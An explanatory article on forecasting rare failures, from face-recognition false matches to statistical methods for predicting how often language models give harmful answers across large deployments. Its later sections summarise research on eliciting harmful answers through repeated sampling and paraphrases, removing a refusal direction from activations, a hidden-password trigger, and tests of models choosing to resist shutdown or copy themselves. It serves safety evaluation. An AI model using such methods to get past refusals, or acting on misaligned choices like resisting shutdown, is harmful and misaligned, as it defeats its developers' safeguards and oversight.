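A gallery of 12 million holds about 3.7% of a population of 330 million, so the formula gives an FPIR of about 0.026% from identical twins. NIST ran 331,254 searches for people who were not enrolled for its 2019 report, and that rate would produce about 85 false positives. A threshold set for an FPIR of 0.1% allows 331 false positives in total, so identical twins would account for about a quarter of them.

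This is a rough estimate. Twinning has become more common since 1980, so the adults in the gallery include fewer twins than today's births would suggest. But a person whose twin has been arrested may be more likely than average to be arrested too. Same-sex fraternal twins and people enrolled twice add further false positives.

The twin term grows in proportion to the gallery, as ordinary false matches do, but it responds differently to the threshold. An operator can offset a tenfold increase in ordinary strangers by cutting FMR tenfold. The share of searches affected by twins still rises with enrollment, reaching about 0.7% when everyone is enrolled. To get a lower FPIR, the operator has to raise the threshold until it rejects twins, and at that point it also rejects many correct matches. A threshold calculated from the scores of ordinary strangers would not account for this problem, because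 two randomly chosen people are almost never twins.

Face recognition has improved a great deal since 2018. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that an algorithm from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in NIST's 12-million test in 2023. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* reports that NIST compares miss rates at an FPIR of 0.3%. That setting is slightly looser than the one at which NEC-3's misses began to rise quickly in the 2019 report, so good results at 0.3% are weak evidence of performance at a stricter setting.

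Tests have not grown larger as accuracy has improved. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) describes a gallery of 12 million as the largest in NIST's evaluation. Any forecast for a face database of a billion people therefore extends NIST's results by a factor of more than 80.

### A thousand attempts at the same query

A similar problem arises when people send a language model the same query many times. Two sets of 1,000 queries can both have an average failure rate of 0.1%. In the first set, every query fails once in 1,000 attempts. In the second, ten queries fail once in ten attempts and the other 990 never fail.

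Asking each query once can't distinguish the two sets, because both produce one failure on average. With 1,000 attempts at every query, the expected number of failures is 1,000 in both sets. These failures are spread across about 632 queries in the first set, while in the second they all come from the same ten queries, which fail about 100 times each.

The simple formula for the chance of at least one failure in k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is exact only when every query has the same risk p of failing on each attempt. If queries differ in risk and p is their average, the formula overstates the share that fail at least once, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first as p increases and then levels off. When the same total risk is spread unevenly, raising the risk of a query that would almost certainly fail anyway barely changes its chance of failing at least once, while lowering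 the risk of a safer query by the same amount reduces its chance much more.

The FPIR of a gallery search also depends on how FMR varies between people. If everyone has an FMR of one in a million, a gallery of a million gives an FPIR of 63%. If 1% of people have an FMR of one in 10,000 and the others never match anyone, the average FMR is the same, but FPIR is only 1%, because only that 1% get false positives, and they get one in almost every search.

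### The beta-binomial model

Most real sets of queries lie between these extremes, with a few risky queries, many safe ones and a range in between. Statisticians often describe such a range with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. The density of failure probabilities is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1),

and the average failure probability is α/(α + β). If each query draws its own p from this distribution and keeps it for all k attempts, the number of failures, j, follows the beta-binomial distribution:

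P(j failures) = C(k, j) × B(j + α, k − j + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The share of queries with at least one failure is 1 minus the probability of none:

1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The smaller α is, for the same average, the more unequal the queries are. The table compares four sets of queries that all have an average failure rate of 0.1%:

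| Attempts per query | All alike | Beta, α = 1, β = 999 | Beta, α = 0.1, β = 99.9 | 1% fail a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50% | 21% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 91% | 37% | 1.0% |

After ten attempts, the first three sets look the same. After 10,000 attempts, almost every query in one set has failed at least once, while 63% of the queries in another have never failed. A developer who stops at ten attempts could not tell which of the three curves to fit.

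If we treat the attempts at one query as a group, the intraclass correlation in this model is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). In the column with α = 0.1, a ρ of only about 0.01 reduces the share of queries with at least one failure after 1,000 attempts from 63% to 21%. A correlation that small would look harmless in most surveys.

### Why the last queries take so long

If a query has probability p of failing on each attempt, its chance of not failing in k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Across a set of queries, the share with no failures often falls much more slowly, as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to queries with very low probabilities of failure.

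After k attempts, a query with p far above 1/k has almost certainly failed at least once, and one with p far below 1/k almost certainly hasn't. The share of queries still without a failure is therefore close to the share with p below about 1/k. Suppose the density of failure probabilities near zero is C × p^(b − 1). The share below 1/k is then proportional to (1/k)^b, and the exact result for large k is

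share without a failure ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b).

A small b means a thick lower tail, with many queries whose risk is tiny but not zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such a tail is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. For a beta distribution, b equals α. In a set of queries with α = 0.1, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of queries without a failure by only about 21%. In that set, 42% of queries have a failure probability below one in a million and would typically need millions of attempts to produce a failure.

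The researchers tested the explanation on two existing datasets. In the first, which tracked successes rather than failures, small open models from the Pythia family attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times. For each problem, the chance of remaining unsolved fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula predicts. The average chance across all problems followed a power law, with exponents from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. According to the fitted curve, the largest model solves about 73% of the problems within 1,000 attempts and 87% within 10,000.

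The second set contained 159 harmful requests, sent repeatedly to commercial models that were current in 2024. An attempt succeeded if the model gave an answer it should have refused. The exponents for these models ranged from 0.26 to 0.49. For one open model, Llama 3 8B, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law. Every request to it succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no requests with very low success rates to slow the decline.

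Schaeffer and colleagues also propose a better way to forecast the curve. The usual method calculates the share of problems solved after various numbers of attempts and fits a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes. Their method fits a distribution to the individual problems' success rates and calculates the curve from it. In simulations with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error in the exponent about tenfold. The usual method needed 100 to 10,000 times as much sampling to reach the same accuracy.

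The distribution is difficult to fit at the lowest failure probabilities, where it matters most. A query that never fails in 10,000 attempts may have a failure probability of one in 100,000, one in a billion or exactly zero. The method counts the queries with no failures and chooses a distribution that puts the right share of queries below one in 10,000, but the shape of the distribution below that point is an assumption. If it continues smoothly towards zero, more queries will keep failing as the number of attempts grows. If the remaining queries have no risk, the curve levels off, as in the right-hand column of the table. Both possibilities can fit the same data, and the simulations could not settle which is correct because they had a power law built in.

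The forecast also requires that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, so it does not cover a user who rewords the question after each refusal.

### A two-parameter curve for identification

Privacy researchers have studied a related problem: how to use results from a small database to predict how many people someone could identify in a large one. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye propose a two-parameter curve that predicts correctness, the share of people in a gallery whom a technique identifies correctly.

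The model starts with exact matching, where the searcher knows a few facts about a person, such as postcode, sex and date of birth. If four people in the gallery share the same facts, a guess has a 25% chance of being right for each of them, so the four together contribute one correct identification on average. The same is true of a group of any size. Correctness is therefore the number of distinct profiles in the gallery divided by the number of people. If a share π_i of the population has profile i, the expected correctness in a gallery of n people is

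κ(n) = (1/n) × Σ_i [1 − (1 − π_i)^n].

The term in brackets is again the chance of at least one event in n trials, where each trial is a person and the event is that the person has profile i. The shape of the curve depends on how unequal the π_i are, just as the curve for repeated attempts depends on how unequal the failure probabilities are.

Nobody knows all the π_i for a large population, so Rocher and colleagues assume that they follow a Pitman–Yor process, a flexible family of distributions for the sizes of groups. It has two parameters here:

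- Entropy, h, measures how much information the known facts carry on average.
- Tail complexity, γ, measures how heavy the tail of group sizes is. It is −1 when a limited number of profiles are all equally common, 0 when group sizes fall off geometrically, and 1 when the tail is heavy.

For most data, entropy, the average amount of information, isn't enough to predict the error rate. Privacy researchers have often used it alone, as in the popular rule that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. The rule assumes that all profiles are equally common. In the two-parameter model, 40 bits identify 99% of the world's population if γ is 0 and only 45% if γ is 1. Daugman could calculate the capacity of iris recognition from entropy because irises differ so little in their risk of a false match.

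The researchers first fitted the model to complete information about group sizes in 400 galleries, 250 from real data such as censuses and surveys and 150 synthetic. Its typical error was 1.7 percentage points, against 18.7 points for a model based on entropy alone. (These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.)

### How far the curve extends

The harder test uses only measurements from small galleries. Rocher and colleagues collected 476 curves of correctness against gallery size. Of these, 400 were for exact matching and 18 were for sparse matching, which identifies people from a few points in a long record, such as several of the apps on their phone. The other 58 came from machine-learning systems that recognise faces, writing styles, movements or patterns of contact. The mathematical derivation covers only exact matching, so the curve's shape is plausible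 but unproven for the other two types.

For each curve, the researchers fitted the model to galleries up to a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of the full size, and predicted correctness at full size. The table gives the errors in percentage points, with those of two common alternatives and of random guesses:

| Extrapolation | Matching | Two-parameter model | Exponential | Polynomial | Random guess |
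|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Exact | 5.1 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 21.4 |
| 10-fold | Machine learning | 10.2 | 17.5 | 26.2 | 19.1 |
| 100-fold | Exact | 12.2 | 26.2 | 33.0 | 28.2 |
| 100-fold | Machine learning | 18.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 25.4 |
| 1,000-fold | Exact | 29.0 | 31.5 | 48.4 | 34.7 |
| 1,000-fold | Machine learning | 23.4 | 34.0 | 38.6 | 28.7 |

At tenfold, the two-parameter model's errors are much smaller than those of the alternatives, but at 1,000-fold it beats random guessing by less than six points. For sparse matching, its error grows from 3.6 points at tenfold to 32.6 at 1,000-fold, where the exponential curve does slightly better, at 30.2. The polynomial is worse than guessing in every row except the first, so fitting the measured points is not enough reason to choose a curve.

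The rows cover different sets of curves because they exclude cases where correctness in the small gallery was still almost perfect or already almost zero. The 1,000-fold results include only 216 of the 400 exact-matching curves and 30 of the 58 machine-learning ones. This may be why the machine-learning error is lower at 200-fold (15.4 points) than at 100-fold. The exclusions also remove some of the hardest cases in practice, since a developer whose small test is almost perfect has very little information about when the decline will start.

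Rocher and colleagues report that a log-linear model, in which correctness falls by the same amount for each tenfold increase in the gallery, also gave large errors, though they don't list it in their main comparison. In one of their examples, a technique identifies 99% of people in a gallery of 100 and 80% in a gallery of 1,000. Their model predicts 21% for a gallery of 10,000. A log-linear fit subtracts another 19 points and predicts 61%, while an exponential decay predicts about 10%. The highest forecast is about six times the lowest, although all three use the same two measurements.

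The curve also covers only searches for people who are in the gallery, so it can't predict how often a search for someone else produces a false match, which is what FPIR measures. And because correctness is an average, a system with a forecast of 99% could consistently misidentify the same 1% of people.

The paper makes some forecasts well beyond the range it tested. Google's FaceNet, a face recognition system measured on up to a million faces, has a γ of 1.0, so the model predicts that its correctness will fall slowly. By that prediction, FaceNet would identify 62% of the world's 7.53 billion people from a single photograph. This is a 7,500-fold extrapolation, and the typical error for machine-learning systems was already 23 points at 1,000-fold.

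## Can rare language-model failures be forecast from a small evaluation set?

When a model passes every query in a test, the passes alone give little more than an upper confidence bound on its failure rate. But two queries that the model refused can differ greatly in how close they came to producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measure how close each query in a small evaluation set came, then extrapolate from the riskiest ones to the even riskier queries that a larger deployment will contain.

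### Three ways to state the risk

The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The riskiest of 1,000 random queries is usually somewhere near Q(1,000), and the riskiest of a million is somewhere near Q(1,000,000). Jones and colleagues use this curve to forecast three measures of risk:

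- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployed queries. The forecast is Q(n).
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, τ. If Q(n′) = τ, the forecast is 1/n′.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when each of the n queries gets one answer.

A developer who expects people to find the most effective wording and post it online will care most about the worst query, because others can then send it thousands of times. If many users each ask once, the aggregate risk is more relevant, and it can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

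### A line through the ten highest scores

A test of 1,000 queries can't show Q(1,000,000) directly. To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, from −2.2 at a probability of 0.01% to 0.37 at 50%. It has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can go on rising without ever implying a probability above 1.

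They then take the ten highest scores and estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that score higher than ψ. In a set of 1,000, this share is about one in 1,000 for the highest score and one in 100 for the tenth highest. They fit a straight line by least squares,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

For the one-in-n query, S is 1/n, so the forecast score is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

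Suppose the one-in-100 query fails with probability 0.0001 and the one-in-1,000 query with probability 0.001. A line through these two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4:

| Query | −ln p | ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 |
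| 1 in a million | 2.91 | −1.07 | 0.054 |

Each tenfold step adds 0.288 to ψ and multiplies −ln p by 0.75. The probability rises tenfold at first, then by a smaller factor each time. If it had kept rising tenfold, it would have reached 1 at one in a million and 10, which is impossible for a probability, at one in ten million.

The same line gives the other two measures. About one query in 6.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%. In a deployment of a million queries, the riskiest 1% would produce five to six failures on average, so the chance of at least one failure is above 99%. Yet the worst query would probably fail only about once in 18 attempts.

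### Why a straight line?

The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. A central theorem of the field is that if the distribution of the highest value, after rescaling, settles into a stable shape as samples grow, that shape belongs to one of three families. For one of these, the Gumbel family, log S is close to a straight line in the tail.

The theorem does not determine which family fits a particular model's scores, or how large the sample must be. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with training. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Searching for the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimization, so they suggest it may follow a similar law. The analogy makes the straight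 line a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it has to come from tests.

Even if the line is right, the measured scores depend on luck. The riskiest of 1,000 random queries is really a one-in-2,000 query or rarer 39% of the time, and a one-in-500 query or more common 14% of the time. In the example, luck of this size would roughly double or halve the highest measured probability, with these effects on the forecasts:

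| Highest probability in the test | Worst query in a million | Queries above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4% | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 0.001 | 5.4% | 1 in 6.6 million |
| 0.002 | 15% | 1 in 330,000 |

A fit to ten scores is more stable than this line through two scores, but Jones and colleagues also warn that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set. Their forecast of how common dangerous queries are is much less stable than their forecast of the worst query.

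### Nineteen dangerous substances

The main tests covered ten chemical and nine biological dangers, such as chlorine gas and ricin. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that would not refuse wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out dangerous information. The researchers removed queries that already contained the key word of the answer.

In most of the tests, a failure meant producing one fixed sentence containing a key ingredient or technique. A program can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence in one pass through the model, without sampling any answers. But the model could give the same information in many other ways, so this probability can be far below the chance of a harmful answer.

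The researchers split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then forecast the worst-query risk for two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base models. They compared the line, which uses only the ten riskiest queries, with a log-normal forecast. The log-normal forecast fits a bell curve to all the scores, so its tail depends mostly on ordinary queries.

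Across all settings, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The line's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

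| Method | Evaluation queries | 10,000 deployed | 50,000 deployed | 90,000 deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 100 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Line | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Log-normal | 100 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Log-normal | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

With 1,000 evaluation queries, the line's error hardly changes as the deployment grows from 10 to 90 times the size of the test. This is encouraging, but the 100,000 queries allowed only one split at the larger deployment sizes, so those columns are based on few forecasts.

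The line's average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, yet 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2,500. Many of these misses may not have mattered in practice, because the probabilities of the fixed sentences were tiny. Measured as differences between probabilities, the average errors were all below 0.02.

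To forecast behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues used the probability of the key word alone, given the start of the sentence, because it is often high enough to cross thresholds between 10% and 90%. They made forecasts only when queries above the threshold were too rare to be expected in the evaluation set. The line's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of six), compared with 3.7 orders of magnitude for the log-normal forecast. Averaging forecasts from many random evaluation sets cut the line's error to a factor of about 2.4, but a developer usually has only one set.

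The aggregate-risk forecasts covered deployments of up to 500,000 queries, with average errors of 1.3 orders of magnitude for the line and 2.5 for the log-normal forecast. The researchers built the larger deployments by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries, so no query in them could be riskier than the riskiest of those 100,000.

A smaller experiment came closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no riskier than the worst in the evaluation set. When some deployment query failed more than half the time but no evaluation query did, the forecasts predicted this in 75% of cases.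 These deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and the probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred samples, so the experiment doesn't cover very rare failures.

### Multiple-choice questions about power

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose misaligned actions, such as gaining power, resisting a shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before users talk to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 of these prompts, for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law. They then asked the model being tested 107 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned, and recorded the probability of the misaligned choice.

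The forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. That average includes many easy cases in which at least one evaluation prompt had already made the misaligned answer likely. When no evaluation prompt had made that answer more than 50% likely, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a smaller advantage. When the researchers averaged the model's choices over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

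The line's forecast of the share of system prompts that would make the misaligned answer the more likely one was off by a factor of about 11, while the log-normal forecast was off by a factor of more than 10,000. The line's forecast was clearly better, though still rough.

The results show that the method can work when users aren't hostile. But a model that picks "resist the shutdown" from two options may act differently when it has real tools and nobody lists its choices. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their questions were also all synthetic.

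### Sampling from a less safe copy

To use the method on real answers, a developer needs the elicitation probability of each query, and estimating it by sampling takes a lot of compute. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is about a 95% chance that 500 samples will contain no harmful answers.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an established technique for estimating rare events. They sample from a copy of the model that they have deliberately made less safe, and then correct for how much likelier the copy was to write each answer. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing answer x, q(x) is the copy's, and h(x) is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for others, the estimate from k samples is

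(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i).

For example, suppose a query has only two possible answers, one of them harmful. The original model gives the harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the copy gives it half the time. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 will be harmful. Each of these gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct probability.

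The researchers make the copy by changing the original model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute, while it runs. They first average the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of this direction from the activations as the copy writes makes it refuse less often.

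Removing all of it can make the estimate worse, because the copy may then generate harmful answers that the original would almost never generate. In that case, nearly all the weights are close to zero and one unusual answer can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore also blend the copy's word probabilities with the original's, or use the copy to generate only the beginning of each answer. They use a tenth of the queries to find the best combination.

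Importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The comparison left out queries for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so the much lower estimates, such as five in a trillion for one question put to Microsoft's Phi-4, have not been checked directly. If the original model occasionally gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy used for sampling hardly ever gives, the estimate will usually be too low. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

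Which model looks safer can depend on how many times each request is sampled. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to a smaller share of requests than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. After about 1,000 samples per request, Llama had the higher share, and after 10,000 the shares were 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen. A developer who chose between them from a few samples might pick the one that more often gives harmful answers to persistent users.

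### Twenty-five ways to ask the same thing

The wording of a request matters as much as persistence. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, not designed to trick the target model. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion with the original wording to 0.15% with the riskiest paraphrase.

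Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate such differences, so the researchers also sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests, first in the original wording and then in the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. An evaluation set that contains each request in only one wording can therefore miss most of the risky requests, even if it covers every topic.

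The researchers then tried to predict the worst-query risk on unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

A random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases went into an evaluation set and the other 70% into a deployment set, and the forecasts agreed well with the results. But the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large. The split was also random, so the evaluation set contained seven or eight paraphrases of a typical request, and the deployment queries were new only in their wording. The chance that the evaluation set missed any given request was about one in 7,500.

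The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the evaluation set contains. For any τ above the highest measured probability, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast risk is zero, however large n is. To forecast higher probabilities, a developer would have to combine importance sampling with an extrapolation such as Jones and colleagues' line. Angell and colleagues suggested this combination but did not test it.

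### One output in a billion

An earlier paper, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), studied a simpler version of the problem with much rarer events. It estimated how often a random input makes a small model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. Wu and Hilton ran models of one, two and four layers on 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once.

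Importance sampling worked best. It sampled more of the inputs that made the target token likely, then reweighted the results to correct for this. The main alternative split the model's internal state on each input into two parts that were uncorrelated across inputs. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method does not require finding an input that produces the token, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

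Wu and Hilton think the alternative to importance sampling could still be useful, because importance sampling fails when the dangerous inputs are too hard to find. For example, a search may never find a model's hidden password, although a user who knows it can trigger the dangerous behaviour at once. Their experiments were far from real use because the inputs were sequences of randomly chosen tokens and the outputs were single tokens.

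Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer would not know those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event in stages. If each stage keeps the most promising tenth of the internal states and varies them, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion.

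On the same kinds of small model, the staged method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's alternative could be more accurate because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe may prefer an estimator that errs high, but one who must investigate every alarm may not.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of rare complete texts instead of single tokens. They used a small model that writes children's stories and looked for stories that were unusually hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the change according to a rule that favours difficult text. It then reweights the results to correct for this preference, as in importance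 sampling. Dorman and colleagues suggest using such estimates for a few prompts as the starting point for Jones and colleagues' extrapolation. However, recognizing a harmful answer is much harder than calculating reading difficulty.

### A test on real prompts

Jones and colleagues' queries all came from a language model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the line on prompts from real people, using 85,601 English prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They drew random evaluation sets of 44 prompts, forecast the highest probability in larger sets, and repeated this 200 times for each of eleven open models from Google and Alibaba.

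For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the worst size tested for each model, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

These factors are the worst from a range of sizes, and 44 prompts is less than half of Jones and colleagues' smallest evaluation set. An offensive first word is also a poor measure of harm. Still, these forecasts were too low, while those of Jones and colleagues were too high about two-thirds of the time, so a developer can't assume that the line will overestimate the risk.

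Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three main causes:

| Cause | Usual effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Chance in the ten highest scores | Too high on average |
| A tail that curves instead of following a line | Too high or too low |
| A rare, risky kind of query missing from the evaluation set | Too low |

The first cause affects every model in the same way, differing only in scale. In a tenfold extrapolation from ten scores, it raises the forecast by about as much as making the deployment 2.2 times as large. Changing how the method assigns a rarity to each score can remove this average bias, but the random error remains.

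The other two causes depend on the model and the queries. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated several other scores for WildChat prompts, including reply length and text toxicity. With 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployed ones, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores. For a score based on offensive first words, the average forecast for ten times as many prompts was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The tail seems to bend more than once, so whether the forecast is too high or too low depends on the size of the evaluation set.

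One proposal is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. Fine-tuning repeatedly splits the training queries into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set, and penalizes the model for the line's error in forecasting the larger set from the smaller one. In a game where prompts were designed to extract a secret password from a small model, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer.

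The results on real prompts were weaker. In the first runs, the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

### From a thousand queries to a billion

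Jones and colleagues argue that forecasts for billions of queries need "only … slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". Each tenfold increase covers the same distance on such a plot, and going from a thousand queries to a billion takes six of these steps. Their tests covered at most three steps, and only about two for the worst-query forecasts from 1,000 queries. The ten scores used to fit each line span one step.

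Their results give some support to the claim, because the error grew little between the shorter and longer forecasts. But they also report that when they used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing test queries, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and that this bias grew with forecast length. Extending the line further also leaves more room for the tail to change shape. In India's identity database, a curve that fitted over a 20-fold range of sizes was wrong by a factor of nine after another 11-fold increase.

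The further a forecast extends, the more kinds of rare query it has to account for. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that works half the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the trick, and its ten highest scores may give no sign of it. In a deployment of a million queries, about ten will use the trick, so the worst-query risk will be at least 50%, compared with the 5.4% predicted by the line in the worked example. A trick that appears once in 100 million queries will probably not appear in a million, but it will appear about ten times in a billion.

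How far the forecast extends matters less for the number of failures than for the worst query, because the worst-query forecast depends entirely on the far end of the line. In the worked example, the riskiest 1% of a billion queries would produce about 5,400 failures. If the line holds, only about 80 of these would come from queries rarer than one in a million. Most would come from moderately rare, moderately risky queries, many of which a larger evaluation set can measure directly.

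All of these forecasts assume that the mix of queries stays the same. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as real queries arrive, which would also shorten the extrapolation. A developer who has scored a million real queries must extrapolate by a factor of a thousand to reach a billion, instead of a factor of a million. At 500 samples per query, scoring a million queries requires 500 million answers. Since the fit uses only the ten highest scores, the developer can avoid most of that work by dropping queries early once they look unlikely to be among the ten.

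## What if deployed queries differ from the test queries?

Most of the estimates so far assume that the test queries are a random sample of deployment queries. Test sets rarely are, because safety testers collect queries they expect to cause trouble, while most users want help with things like recipes, homework and emails. A bigger test of the same kind doesn't solve this, since even a million hostile queries would provide almost no information about the failure rate on ordinary requests, however precisely they measured the rate on hostile ones.

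### Weighting the failure rate by query type

If a developer can sort queries into types, the overall failure rate is a weighted average:

p = Σ w_s p_s,

where w_s is the share of deployed queries that belong to type s, and p_s is the failure rate for that type.

Suppose users send two types of query, hostile and ordinary. Hostile queries make up 0.1% of use, and the model fails on 2% of them, so they add 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.002% to the overall failure rate. Ordinary queries make up the other 99.9%, and the model has passed 500 ordinary tests without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate on ordinary queries could still be as high as 0.6%, so they could add about 0.6% to the overall rate, 300 times as much as the hostile ones. In a billion queries, the developer should expect about 20,000 failures on hostile queries and between zero and 6 million on ordinary ones.

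Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from ordinary traffic, which many safety tests barely sample. To lower the upper bound on its failure rate to 0.002%, the developer would need 150,000 tests on ordinary queries without a failure.

Under a rule from survey statistics, a developer with a fixed number of tests gets the most precise overall estimate by testing each type of query in proportion to w_s √(p_s(1 − p_s)), where w_s is the type's share of deployed queries and p_s is its failure rate. If ordinary queries fail once in 100,000 times, this means about 23 ordinary tests for every hostile one. But the rule counts all failures as equally bad. If a failure on a hostile query could help someone build a weapon, while a failure on an ordinary one gives someone a bad recipe, the developer has good reason to test far more hostile queries than the rule suggests.

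### What a test set is worth after weighting

Developers can apply the same correction to individual test queries. Each query gets an importance weight, which is its type's share of deployment divided by its type's share of the test set. If y_i is 1 when query i fails and 0 when it passes, the weighted failure rate is

Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i.

Large weights make this estimate less precise, because a few queries then decide the result. The effective sample size measures the loss:

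(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

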